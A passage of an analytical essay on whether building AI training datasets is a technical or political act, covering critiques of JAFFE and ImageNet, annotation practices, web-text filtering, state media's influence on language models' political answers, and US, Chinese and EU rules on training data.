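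Lyons also denies that using seven categories commits anyone to a theory of seven emotional states. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of the theory that Crawford and Paglen were attacking, has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, and nobody concludes that she believes in only five emotions. This is a good objection to inferring people's beliefs from the categories they use. It is weaker as a defense of a program trained on JAFFE, which will assign one of the seven labels to every face, whatever the dataset's makers believed.

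Lyons's second complaint is about consent. Crawford and Paglen showed the JAFFE images in an exhibition in Milan and at a fashion event in Paris, but the women pictured had agreed to non-commercial scientific research. The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the Milan exhibition, maintained that it was such research, although the foundation sold tickets and a catalogue. Photographs of the exhibits by visitors and professionals spread online, and Lyons found one for sale at Getty Images that clearly showed one of the women's faces. She was shocked when he told her. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves in the exhibition could ask for their pictures to be removed, but Lyons answers that consent has to come first.

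None of this shows that Crawford and Paglen were wrong about ImageNet. If they mistreated the ten women, it was by using the women's pictures in a way the women hadn't accepted, which is close to their own complaint about datasets taken from the web. Lyons himself says he sympathises with their aims.

Lyons's criticism does more damage to Crawford and Paglen's method, which they call an archaeology of datasets. They tried to work out a dataset's principles from its structure, and they seem to have got JAFFE's purpose wrong. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) goes through their claims about JAFFE and calls the account a straw man. Lyons has a personal stake in the dispute, but anyone can check what his first article reported.

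### What 114 papers leave out

Studying many datasets is one way to avoid relying too much on a single one. Scheuerman and colleagues listed 487 computer-vision datasets. They selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and randomly sampled 100 of the others, preserving the proportions that dealt with faces, bodies or neither. This gave them 113 datasets described in 114 publications, since they counted two ImageNet papers separately.

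The researchers recorded 95 facts about each dataset, such as whether its makers had paid their annotators, and collected statements that showed what the makers thought important. They concluded that the field favours four values and neglects four others.

| Favoured value | Neglected value | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care: slower work, with more thought for the people involved | Of 63 papers that used human annotators, 4 reported whether the annotators were paid |
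| Universality | Contextuality: making data for a particular place and use | One ImageNet paper promised the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world" |
| Impartiality | Positionality: saying how the makers' and annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements | Five papers described the annotators' demographics |
| Model work | Data work | 97 of the 114 papers presented a new algorithm |

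Much of this evidence consists of omissions. A team that paid well may have left payment out of its paper to meet an eight-page limit. Only 5 of the 100 datasets with people in them came with any mention of an ethics review, but some of the other teams may have had one and thought it too routine to report. The average dataset in the sample also dates from 2011, when few reviewers asked about such things. The counts are good evidence of what the field required authors to disclose, but weaker evidence of what authors cared about.

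Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that computer-vision researchers might describe their own values differently, but see their openness about their own perspective as a strength. Each author checked five of the others' datasets, chosen at random, and they discussed any disagreements, but they didn't calculate how often two people working independently would have recorded the same answers. Their openness is welcome, but we can't tell from it whether somebody with a different perspective would have found the same four pairs.

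The evidence is stronger where authors did explain themselves. One team building a face dataset wanted pictures of people before and after plastic surgery. They wrote that such pictures were extremely difficult to get because of privacy concerns, and collected them from the web instead. The team knew that people might object, and treated the objection as an obstacle to collecting data.

The preference for impartiality matters most for sorting people. When two annotators disagree about a dog's breed, at least one is wrong, and a good procedure should find out which. Dataset makers often treat disagreements about people the same way. But Scheuerman and colleagues cite research by Patton and others in which people familiar with gang activity labelled Twitter posts significantly differently from people who weren't. If a phrase sounds like a threat to an outsider and a song lyric to someone from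 the neighbourhood, it would be better to find out who knows more than to average their answers, and the people the dataset describes may well know more.

### Who tells annotators what they are looking at

Annotators rarely get to settle such disagreements. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which Miceli and colleagues found that top-down communication and improvised changes to datasets shut data workers out of parts of the process that concerned them. A client who writes the instructions can therefore decide how a picture is labeled without looking at it.

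Engdahl spent fourteen months following the makers of a large video dataset announced in 2021. Almost a thousand people in several countries had worn cameras while they cooked, did carpentry or played games. A corporate team was responsible for the annotation, which the project hired two companies in the Global South to do. Their workers produced about four million sentences, which the makers estimated took almost thirty years of work.

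The guidelines were very detailed. In one example, the annotator had to mark when a person picked up the knife and the apple, mark when they finished, and write that the person was slicing an apple. Two workers described the same five minutes of video so that the makers could have richer descriptions and correct mistakes. The makers weren't interested in what the people in the videos felt or intended.

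These rules tightly restricted the annotators, but they also prevented many of the problems in ImageNet. Annotators who could describe only visible actions couldn't label someone a snob, for example. The people in the videos had also agreed to take part, and universities had reviewed the project's ethics. Not every category was imposed on the annotators, either. Some instructions asked them to describe a video as if to someone who couldn't see it, and software then built categories from what they wrote.

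Consistent instructions are useful because a model can't learn much from labels that mean something different to each annotator. Problems arise when an annotator notices that a category doesn't fit and has no way to say so. Engdahl's study doesn't show how often that happened, because it used interviews with computer scientists and practitioners, and some recorded interviews with the people in the videos, but none with annotators.

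Even plain descriptions of actions depended on earlier choices. To decide what counted as daily life, the makers took a list of activities from an American government survey, which classifies cooking breakfast as a household activity, not childcare. This makes no difference to a program that has to recognise a frying pan, but it would matter in estimating parents' unpaid care with the same categories, because a father making breakfast for three children would be counted as providing none.

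### Asking the people with something at stake

In their post, Yang and colleagues mention identifying swimmers to monitor their safety as a case in which labelling people might be justified. They add that each application needs its own ethical judgement. This suggests that one could find out whether a particular act of sorting is technical by first specifying its use, then checking whether informed people with different interests agree about the category.

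Suppose a railway station wants cameras to recognise wheelchair users so that staff can bring a ramp. Researchers could explain the system to wheelchair users, station staff and other passengers, including what happens when it makes a mistake and who keeps the pictures. Each group would then say separately whether the category should exist for this purpose and which of a few hundred pictures belong in it. They could repeat this for an employer who wants to run the same model on job applicants' photographs.

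If the groups disagree only about borderline pictures, such as someone pushing an empty wheelchair, a clearer definition may be enough, and writing one is a technical job. But if wheelchair users accept the station's system and reject the employer's, better labels won't help, because both systems could use the same labels.

Agreement among annotators who follow the same guidelines isn't a substitute for this, since enough of ImageNet's workers agreed on a label for the Bahamians in costume. A majority vote wouldn't be enough either, because other passengers greatly outnumber wheelchair users and have much less to lose. An agreement can also expire, as the Library of Congress discovered, so researchers would have to ask again when the use or the public's view of it changes.

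## Whether the choice of text changes the politics of a language model

The developers of a language model can't consult the people who wrote their training text the way railway staff can consult wheelchair users about a category before using it. The text comes from many millions of web pages, and it has no labels to dispute. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word, so its developers mainly choose which words it will have to predict. They usually choose by quality and cost. If the choice also changes the model's answers about governments and policies, those standards overlook a political effect.

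Developers generally train a model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly taken from the web. During post-training, it learns to answer questions from much smaller sets of example conversations and from judgements about which answers are better. Some researchers think post-training determines a model's politics, in which case the choice of web text would matter much less.

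### How a web page becomes training text

A program called a crawler collects the raw text by following links and saving the pages it finds. It can save only pages it can open, so newspapers with paywalls are often missing from the start.

Developers then discard more than half of what the crawler saved. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes this process for one English collection. Its makers first removed sites using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the web address. They then extracted the text of each page and checked its language. They removed about half of the documents because they weren't in English, and 24% of the rest because they failed the quality tests. Another 12% were duplicates.

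Blocklists can remove harmless sites along with bad ones. Several collections use UT1, a set of lists that schools use to control what pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates UT1 two or three times a week, and its adult list has about 3.7 million entries. The makers of a Japanese collection added their own rules to UT1 to catch as many bad sites as possible. They acknowledge in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) that many harmless sites ended up on their list.

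Language detection can also remove some English. The Google team that built C4, a collection of web text, kept a page only if software was at least 99% sure it was in English. A page that mixed English and Spanish might well fail this test.

Some quality tests are fixed rules. C4's makers dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences, which removes menus and buttons but also many poems. Other tests use a classifier, a small model that learns to tell examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good examples, which somebody has to choose.

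Removing duplicates from training data changes how much each text counts. If a thousand sites copy a ministry's press release and all the copies are kept, the model is trained on it a thousand times. Deduplication can reduce this to once, unless the sites changed the wording enough to make the copies look different.

### Whose writing the filters removed

C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words, which they had decided not to edit. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared versions of C4 made with and without this filter. Using software that guesses a writer's dialect, the study found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets and may partly treat vulgar writing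 as a sign of dialect, so the true gap could be smaller.

Quality classifiers can also favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. This kept the genre the same, and they used each school's ZIP code to find out what sort of area it was in. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores didn't track how factual a news source was, so it seems to have measured mostly how closely a text resembled the examples chosen to represent high quality.

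These studies measured what the filters removed. They didn't test whether a model trained on the remaining text had different political views.

Developers now often use language models to judge the quality of training text. FineWeb-Edu's developers trained a classifier on ratings from one of Meta's Llama models, then kept the 1.3 trillion tokens it rated educational. DCLM, another filtered collection, has more conversational text. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of academic knowledge, while models trained on DCLM did better on tests of common sense. SmolLM2's developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Which text counts as good therefore depends partly on which tests developers care about.

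The newer filters haven't clearly solved the older problems. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters, including some that use a large model to rate each page, and found that most were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African American Language. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic material gets through quality filters, so developers can't rely on them to remove abuse.

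Some filters are openly political. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so Russian web pages on some topics give a false impression of what people think. This is a technical argument about an unrepresentative sample. But the developers also object that some of the text justifies military aggression, which is a political judgement, though a reasonable one. If training text does affect a model's answers, keeping the propaganda would also have been a political choice.

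### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, came close to a controlled test of whether the choice of text changes a model's politics. Mainland China has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and people there are more likely to use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia about sixteen times as large. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names and wait for approval before a change appears. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, they may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the dissident Wu'erkaixi, they got an error message.

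Other researchers had already used the same algorithm to make word embeddings from each encyclopedia. A word embedding turns every word into a list of numbers (300 in this case), so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. If we think of each list as an arrow, we can measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yang and Roberts scored each political word as follows:

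score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

To illustrate with invented numbers, "democracy" might have an average similarity of 0.30 to the positive words and 0.20 to the negative ones in the Wikipedia embedding, giving it a score of 0.10. If the averages in the Baidu Baike embedding were 0.20 and 0.25, its score there would be −0.05, so the word would have worse associations in Baidu Baike.

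They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. One set reflected the Communist Party's propaganda, which associates China's system with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of evaluative words. The table shows the gap between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means Baidu Baike was less favourable.

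| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Most of these results are what one would expect from censorship. The results for dissidents were mixed, since Baidu Baike was less favourable to them when measured with the propaganda words but not with the general ones. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents for their names to acquire clear associations.

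They then tested whether the embeddings affect a practical task. They labelled about 5,000 ordinary news headlines by sentiment and trained three kinds of classifier on them, once with each encyclopedia's embeddings. On about 12,600 headlines containing political words, the Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. The gaps for freedom, democracy and collective action were smallest in the most accurate kind of classifier, and there was no clear difference for headlines about surveillance.

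Both the Baidu Baike and the Wikipedia classifiers made mistakes. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. People labelled it positive, but one of the Baidu Baike classifiers labelled it negative. The question in another headline was whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture. People labelled that headline negative, but the Wikipedia version of the classifier mislabelled it.

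Overall accuracy was almost the same with either source. The best classifier got 82.8% right with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, and the other two classifiers also did slightly better with Baidu Baike. An engineer who judged by accuracy alone would have picked Baidu Baike and might not have noticed that its errors had a political pattern.

The comparison isolates the effect of the text well, because the algorithm, headlines, labels and types of classifier were the same for both encyclopedias. But the encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of those differences. Unlike chatbots, word embeddings don't generate answers or go through post-training, so we need other evidence about chatbots.

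### State media in the training text

Yang and Roberts later joined a much larger study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for long passages from them in CulturaX, a public collection of web text with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. About 3.1 million of these documents (1.64%) shared enough wording with the articles to suggest copying, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

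Filtering this material out by web address would be hard, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites and the rest had spread elsewhere on the web. CulturaX's makers had removed duplicates, but the material remained.

In some languages, state media make up a much larger share of the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the figure at up to 17.8% for Uyghur. A developer who wants a model to work in Uyghur has few other sources.

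Commercial developers seldom reveal their training text, but their models were probably trained on some state media. Waight and colleagues gave several of these models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media articles. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

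Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China's politics.

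After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

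Because Waight and colleagues changed the text and kept the post-training the same, their experiment is evidence of cause and effect. But it may exaggerate the effect in commercial models. The articles came late in Llama 2's training, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas a company may mix them in with the rest of its training data. The post-training was also fairly simple, and a company trying to make its model politically balanced might remove more of the effect.

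The evidence about commercial models is correlational. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Waight and colleagues then examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

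State media would explain this pattern, but other things might too. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even when no official tells them what to write. Post-training may also work differently in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the language of a question was particularly effective at changing a model's political stance, and inferred that pretraining text plays a key role. That is plausible, but changing the language of a question doesn't change the model's training data, so it can't show where the stance came from.

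### Retraining on Grokipedia and on old newspapers

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) also compared two encyclopedias in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They further trained copies of the Qwen3 model on 52,304 articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sets covered the same subjects. The models then debated political questions with simulated left-wing and right-wing users.

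One study measured how often a model accepted arguments from left-wing and right-wing users who defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it would burden workers and the other because the state was overreaching. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller of two Qwen3 models was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. The larger model favored left-wing users by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by almost zero after training on Grokipedia.

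The result from Elbouanani and colleagues shows that a fairly small amount of text can change how a model responds to political arguments. But they changed the text used at the end of training, not the huge collection the model started with, so someone who thinks the last stage of training decides a model's politics could cite the same result.

Other researchers have trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, including Talkie-1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that Talkie-1930 was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads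 drunkenness.

Unsurprisingly, a model trained on such newspapers writes like them. The prompt also named the topic, and when the larger model was given a neutral opening instead, it produced a birth notice. These examples show that the text determines which views a model can imitate. They are weaker evidence about modern collections, which contain almost every political view in different proportions.

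### The political content of open collections

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the proportions of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents for three families of models whose training text is public. They took large random samples, excluded code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document.

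| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

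Well over 90% of the documents in every collection were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them. When Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles, it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Which documents count as left-leaning also depends on where one puts the centre.

They then compared the text with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they scored the text by subtracting the number of documents that opposed a policy from the number that supported it, then dividing by the total of both. If 70 documents supported a policy and 30 opposed it, the score would be 0.4. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting guides and put each statement to a model 2,160 times in various wordings.

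The scores for text and model had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training. Ceron and colleagues say this is an association and doesn't prove that changing the text would change the model's answers.

The pretraining collections agreed with one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match the Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb, although Falcon never trained on the Pile. With collections this similar, the correlation can't show whether choosing one over another makes a difference. The choice among the usual English web collections may even matter little, because they all lean the same way.

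### Whether later training sets the politics instead

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that bias for or against particular countries comes from post-training. They tested seven models from seven developers, before and after post-training, on invented disputes between two countries. In one dispute, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. Each model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably.

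Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, although it had learned mainly from Chinese text. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, and it was the only one of the seven models that ended up clearly favouring China. Pretraining text alone does not easily explain this change. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese ones became more favourable. This general pattern is weaker evidence, because a split of at least six to one among seven developers would happen by chance about one time in eight.

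A model that shows no preference before post-training may still have learned political views. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". Its completions seemed to match whichever political voice the sentence suggested. After post-training, it gave balanced summaries instead.

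Tam also looked inside the model for patterns of activity that distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets. Strengthening some of these patterns made the earlier version write partisan text but had little effect on the post-trained version. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan knowledge in the model but disconnects it from the model's answers. This evidence comes from one fairly small model. Tam also found the patterns in the post-trained version, so they may not mean quite the same thing in the earlier one.

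If Tam is right, Bladon and Bent's result is less of a problem for people who think the text matters. A model that can imitate both sides may look neutral when its answers are averaged, and post-training may then teach it to favour one side. Bladon and Bent accept that the earlier versions may have biases that their questions don't reveal.

Their own figures are also weak evidence that the text has an effect. Even before post-training, all seven models were somewhat more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Most differences were small, and one model hardly ever gave a usable answer at that stage. But the direction is what we would expect if Chinese and English web pages portray China differently.

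Research on other kinds of bias doesn't settle which stage matters more. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed a small model through post-training and found that its score for social stereotypes stayed at about 0.59 after the first step. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a larger model's total bias rose from 17.8% before post-training to 51.5% at the end. The two papers used different models and tests, so both results may be correct.

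Even if post-training does set a model's politics, training data isn't purely technical, because post-training uses datasets too. People write or choose the example conversations and decide which answers are better. In Ceron and colleagues' samples, the example conversations for OLMo 3 leaned further left than any of the pretraining collections. Humans affect the model largely through the data they produce, although Bladon and Bent's title contrasts the two. Their argument is a good reason to examine the smaller post-training datasets more closely, and not only the enormous pretraining ones.

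### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers could compare the effects of pretraining and post-training by changing each one separately. They would pretrain one group of models from scratch on a collection that includes Chinese state media, and another group on the same collection with those articles replaced. The replacements should cover the same events and be about as long, so that both groups learn about the same subjects. Half of each group would then get one kind of post-training and the other half a different kind, at least one of which a company already uses.

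The researchers would ask every model the same political questions in Chinese and English, and people who didn't know which model was which would judge the answers. Each combination would need several training runs, because two models can differ by chance even if their text is identical. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of answers favourable to the Chinese government:

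| Pretraining text | Simple post-training | Post-training for political balance |
|---|---|---|
| With state media | 70% | 52% |
| With replacements | 55% | 51% |

In this case, the choice of text would make a difference of 15 percentage points after simple post-training but only one point after post-training for balance. If the gap stayed at 15 points in both columns, post-training wouldn't be removing the effect of the text. If there were no gap in either column, the choice of text wouldn't matter for these questions.

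The first models could be small, since training many large ones would be expensive. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the gap grows or shrinks. If it disappeared in large models after the kind of post-training that companies use, developers could reasonably choose web text by quality and cost and deal with political balance later. If it remained, their choice of text would be political even if they ignored the text's politics.

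## Whether a dataset can be made politically neutral by rule

Governments have made rules about what AI models learn and say. The United States requires the language models its agencies buy to give neutral answers. China limits how much unlawful material can go into training text, and the European Union will require "sufficiently representative" data for AI systems whose mistakes could seriously harm people. Elon Musk has also proposed correcting everything people have written and training his company's model on the result.

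| Rule | What it covers | How anyone checks compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of July 2025 and budget office guidance | Mainly outputs | Agencies read documents from the seller | In force, but the guidance lapses in December 2027 |
| US purchasing agency's contract clause | Outputs | The government may run its own tests | In force since 19 October 2026 |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data and outputs | People and software check samples against a list of risks | In force since 1 November 2025 |
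| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Training and test data | Mostly the developer's own assessment, which regulators can inspect | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Training data | The EU's AI Office can demand corrections | Applies to new models, while older ones have until August 2027 |

### Neutral answers for the US government

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find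 out about them.

Because of the word "intentionally", the order, read literally, is harder on a developer who tries to correct a political imbalance in a dataset than on one who leaves it in place. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection they examined. A developer who picked one of those collections because it was large and cheap didn't intend the model to lean either way. A developer who noticed the imbalance and added conservative essays to correct it would have deliberately acted on a political judgement.

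Sellers can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for instance, the standing instructions they give the model. A model with openly socialist or conservative instructions might therefore qualify. Disclosure is reasonable to ask for, but it only shows a model's politics and doesn't make the model neutral.

One of the order's complaints is that an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, an error that anyone who wanted a historical picture could object to, whatever their politics. But the only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as including the use of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both and disagree about how much they explain. If a user asks why two groups earn different amounts, an honest summary of the research may have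 to mention these concepts, so a developer could have trouble following both of the order's principles.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its version of the neutrality principle drops the order's mention of DEI, which makes it more even-handed. Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report answers that break the principles, and a summary "card" about the model, the system or the data. Because a card about the model is enough, an agency can buy a model without learning much about its training text.

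An agency that wants more detail may ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, or ask for the results of bias tests. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves. OMB recognises that a tool's use matters, and notes that neutrality will probably be less relevant than truthfulness for one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Agencies have since responded differently. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) passed OMB's instructions on to its contracting officers in May. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, in a memo of 20 October, called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates that officials can adapt.

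The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, softened the wording of a draft contract clause on AI. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had serious objections to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately. If GSA ends a contract because the seller broke it, the seller pays no more than 25% of the order's value towards removing the model.

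But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend it at any time. Engineers can't design for a factor that officials haven't named yet. The clause formally requires less of sellers but leaves officials a lot of freedom to decide what counts as biased. GSA still has to take the clause through formal rulemaking, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, so the wording may change again.

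### Counting unlawful text in China

China's standard is much more precise, and it isn't meant to be neutral. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as infringing copyright or discriminating by gender or age. But the list begins with violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image.

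Developers have to keep these risks out of their training data and their models' answers:

- Before collecting from a source, such as a website, they check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls under one of 29 of the risks, they must not collect from that source.
- After collecting, they check a sample from each source again and apply the same limit.
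- They then filter everything. To test the result, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass.
- People and software also test the finished model, each using at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The sample of 4,000 is large enough to give fairly reliable results. If a share *p* of a collection is unlawful, the share in a random sample of *n* items will typically differ from it by about

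standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 5% of a collection is unlawful, the formula gives about 0.34 percentage points. The collection would pass only if no more than 4% of the sample were unlawful, which would happen about once in 500 tries. An engineer can calculate this without an opinion about socialism, but somebody first has to decide which items harm the national image, and the formula doesn't help with that decision.

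The 5% limit can also remove much lawful text. Suppose a forum has 10,000 pages, mostly about cooking and football, and the people checking it would object to 600 of them. If the sample shows the same 6% rate, the developer has to leave out the whole forum, including the 9,400 pages the checkers would accept. By contrast, a collection of government-scripted articles would probably do very well on the political part of the check.

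A model also cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. It must refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions but no more than 5% of another, which covers subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs.

A companion standard covers only training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. According to a note in the translation, "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

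It isn't clear how strictly companies follow any of this. The main standard is formally only recommended, but officials can use it when they register AI services, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET questions whether the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

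### Three meanings of "representative"

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data that developers use to train and test "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

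"Representative" can mean several things. Suppose that software in a tourist region learns from 10,000 recorded emergency calls to judge how urgent a new call is. Native speakers of the local language make up 80% of the residents, but because of the tourists they make only half of the calls. The software makes more mistakes with other speakers, whose accents vary more. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the error rate for each group is

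error rate = difficulty ÷ √(number of recordings from that group)

where the difficulty is 4 for native speakers and 8 for everyone else. With 8,000 recordings of native speakers, for example, the error rate for that group is 4 ÷ 89.4, or 4.5%.

| What the dataset does | Native recordings | Other recordings | Native errors | Other errors | Errors over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the residents | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
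| Matches the callers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| Gives equal accuracy | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Matching the residents produces the most errors, and most of them affect non-native speakers. The choice between the other two datasets is harder. If the region switched from matching the callers to equal accuracy, the software would misjudge about 119 fewer calls from non-native speakers and 164 more from native speakers out of every 10,000 calls. Checking the recordings can't settle the choice, because all of them are genuine. A developer who only wanted the fewest errors would use neither dataset, since about 3,900 native and 6,100 non-native recordings would lower the overall error rate to 8.3%.

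More data would remove the conflict. With 5,000 recordings of native speakers and 20,000 of other speakers, both error rates would be 5.7%, and neither group would get worse service than it had when the dataset matched the callers. But somebody would have to pay for 15,000 more recordings, and the region might need the software before those were ready.

Article 10 gives the developer some guidance. The data must suit the people the system will be used on and the place where it will operate, which seems to rule out matching the residents and to favour matching the callers. But the duty to look for discrimination may push a developer towards equal accuracy, and the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how far to go.

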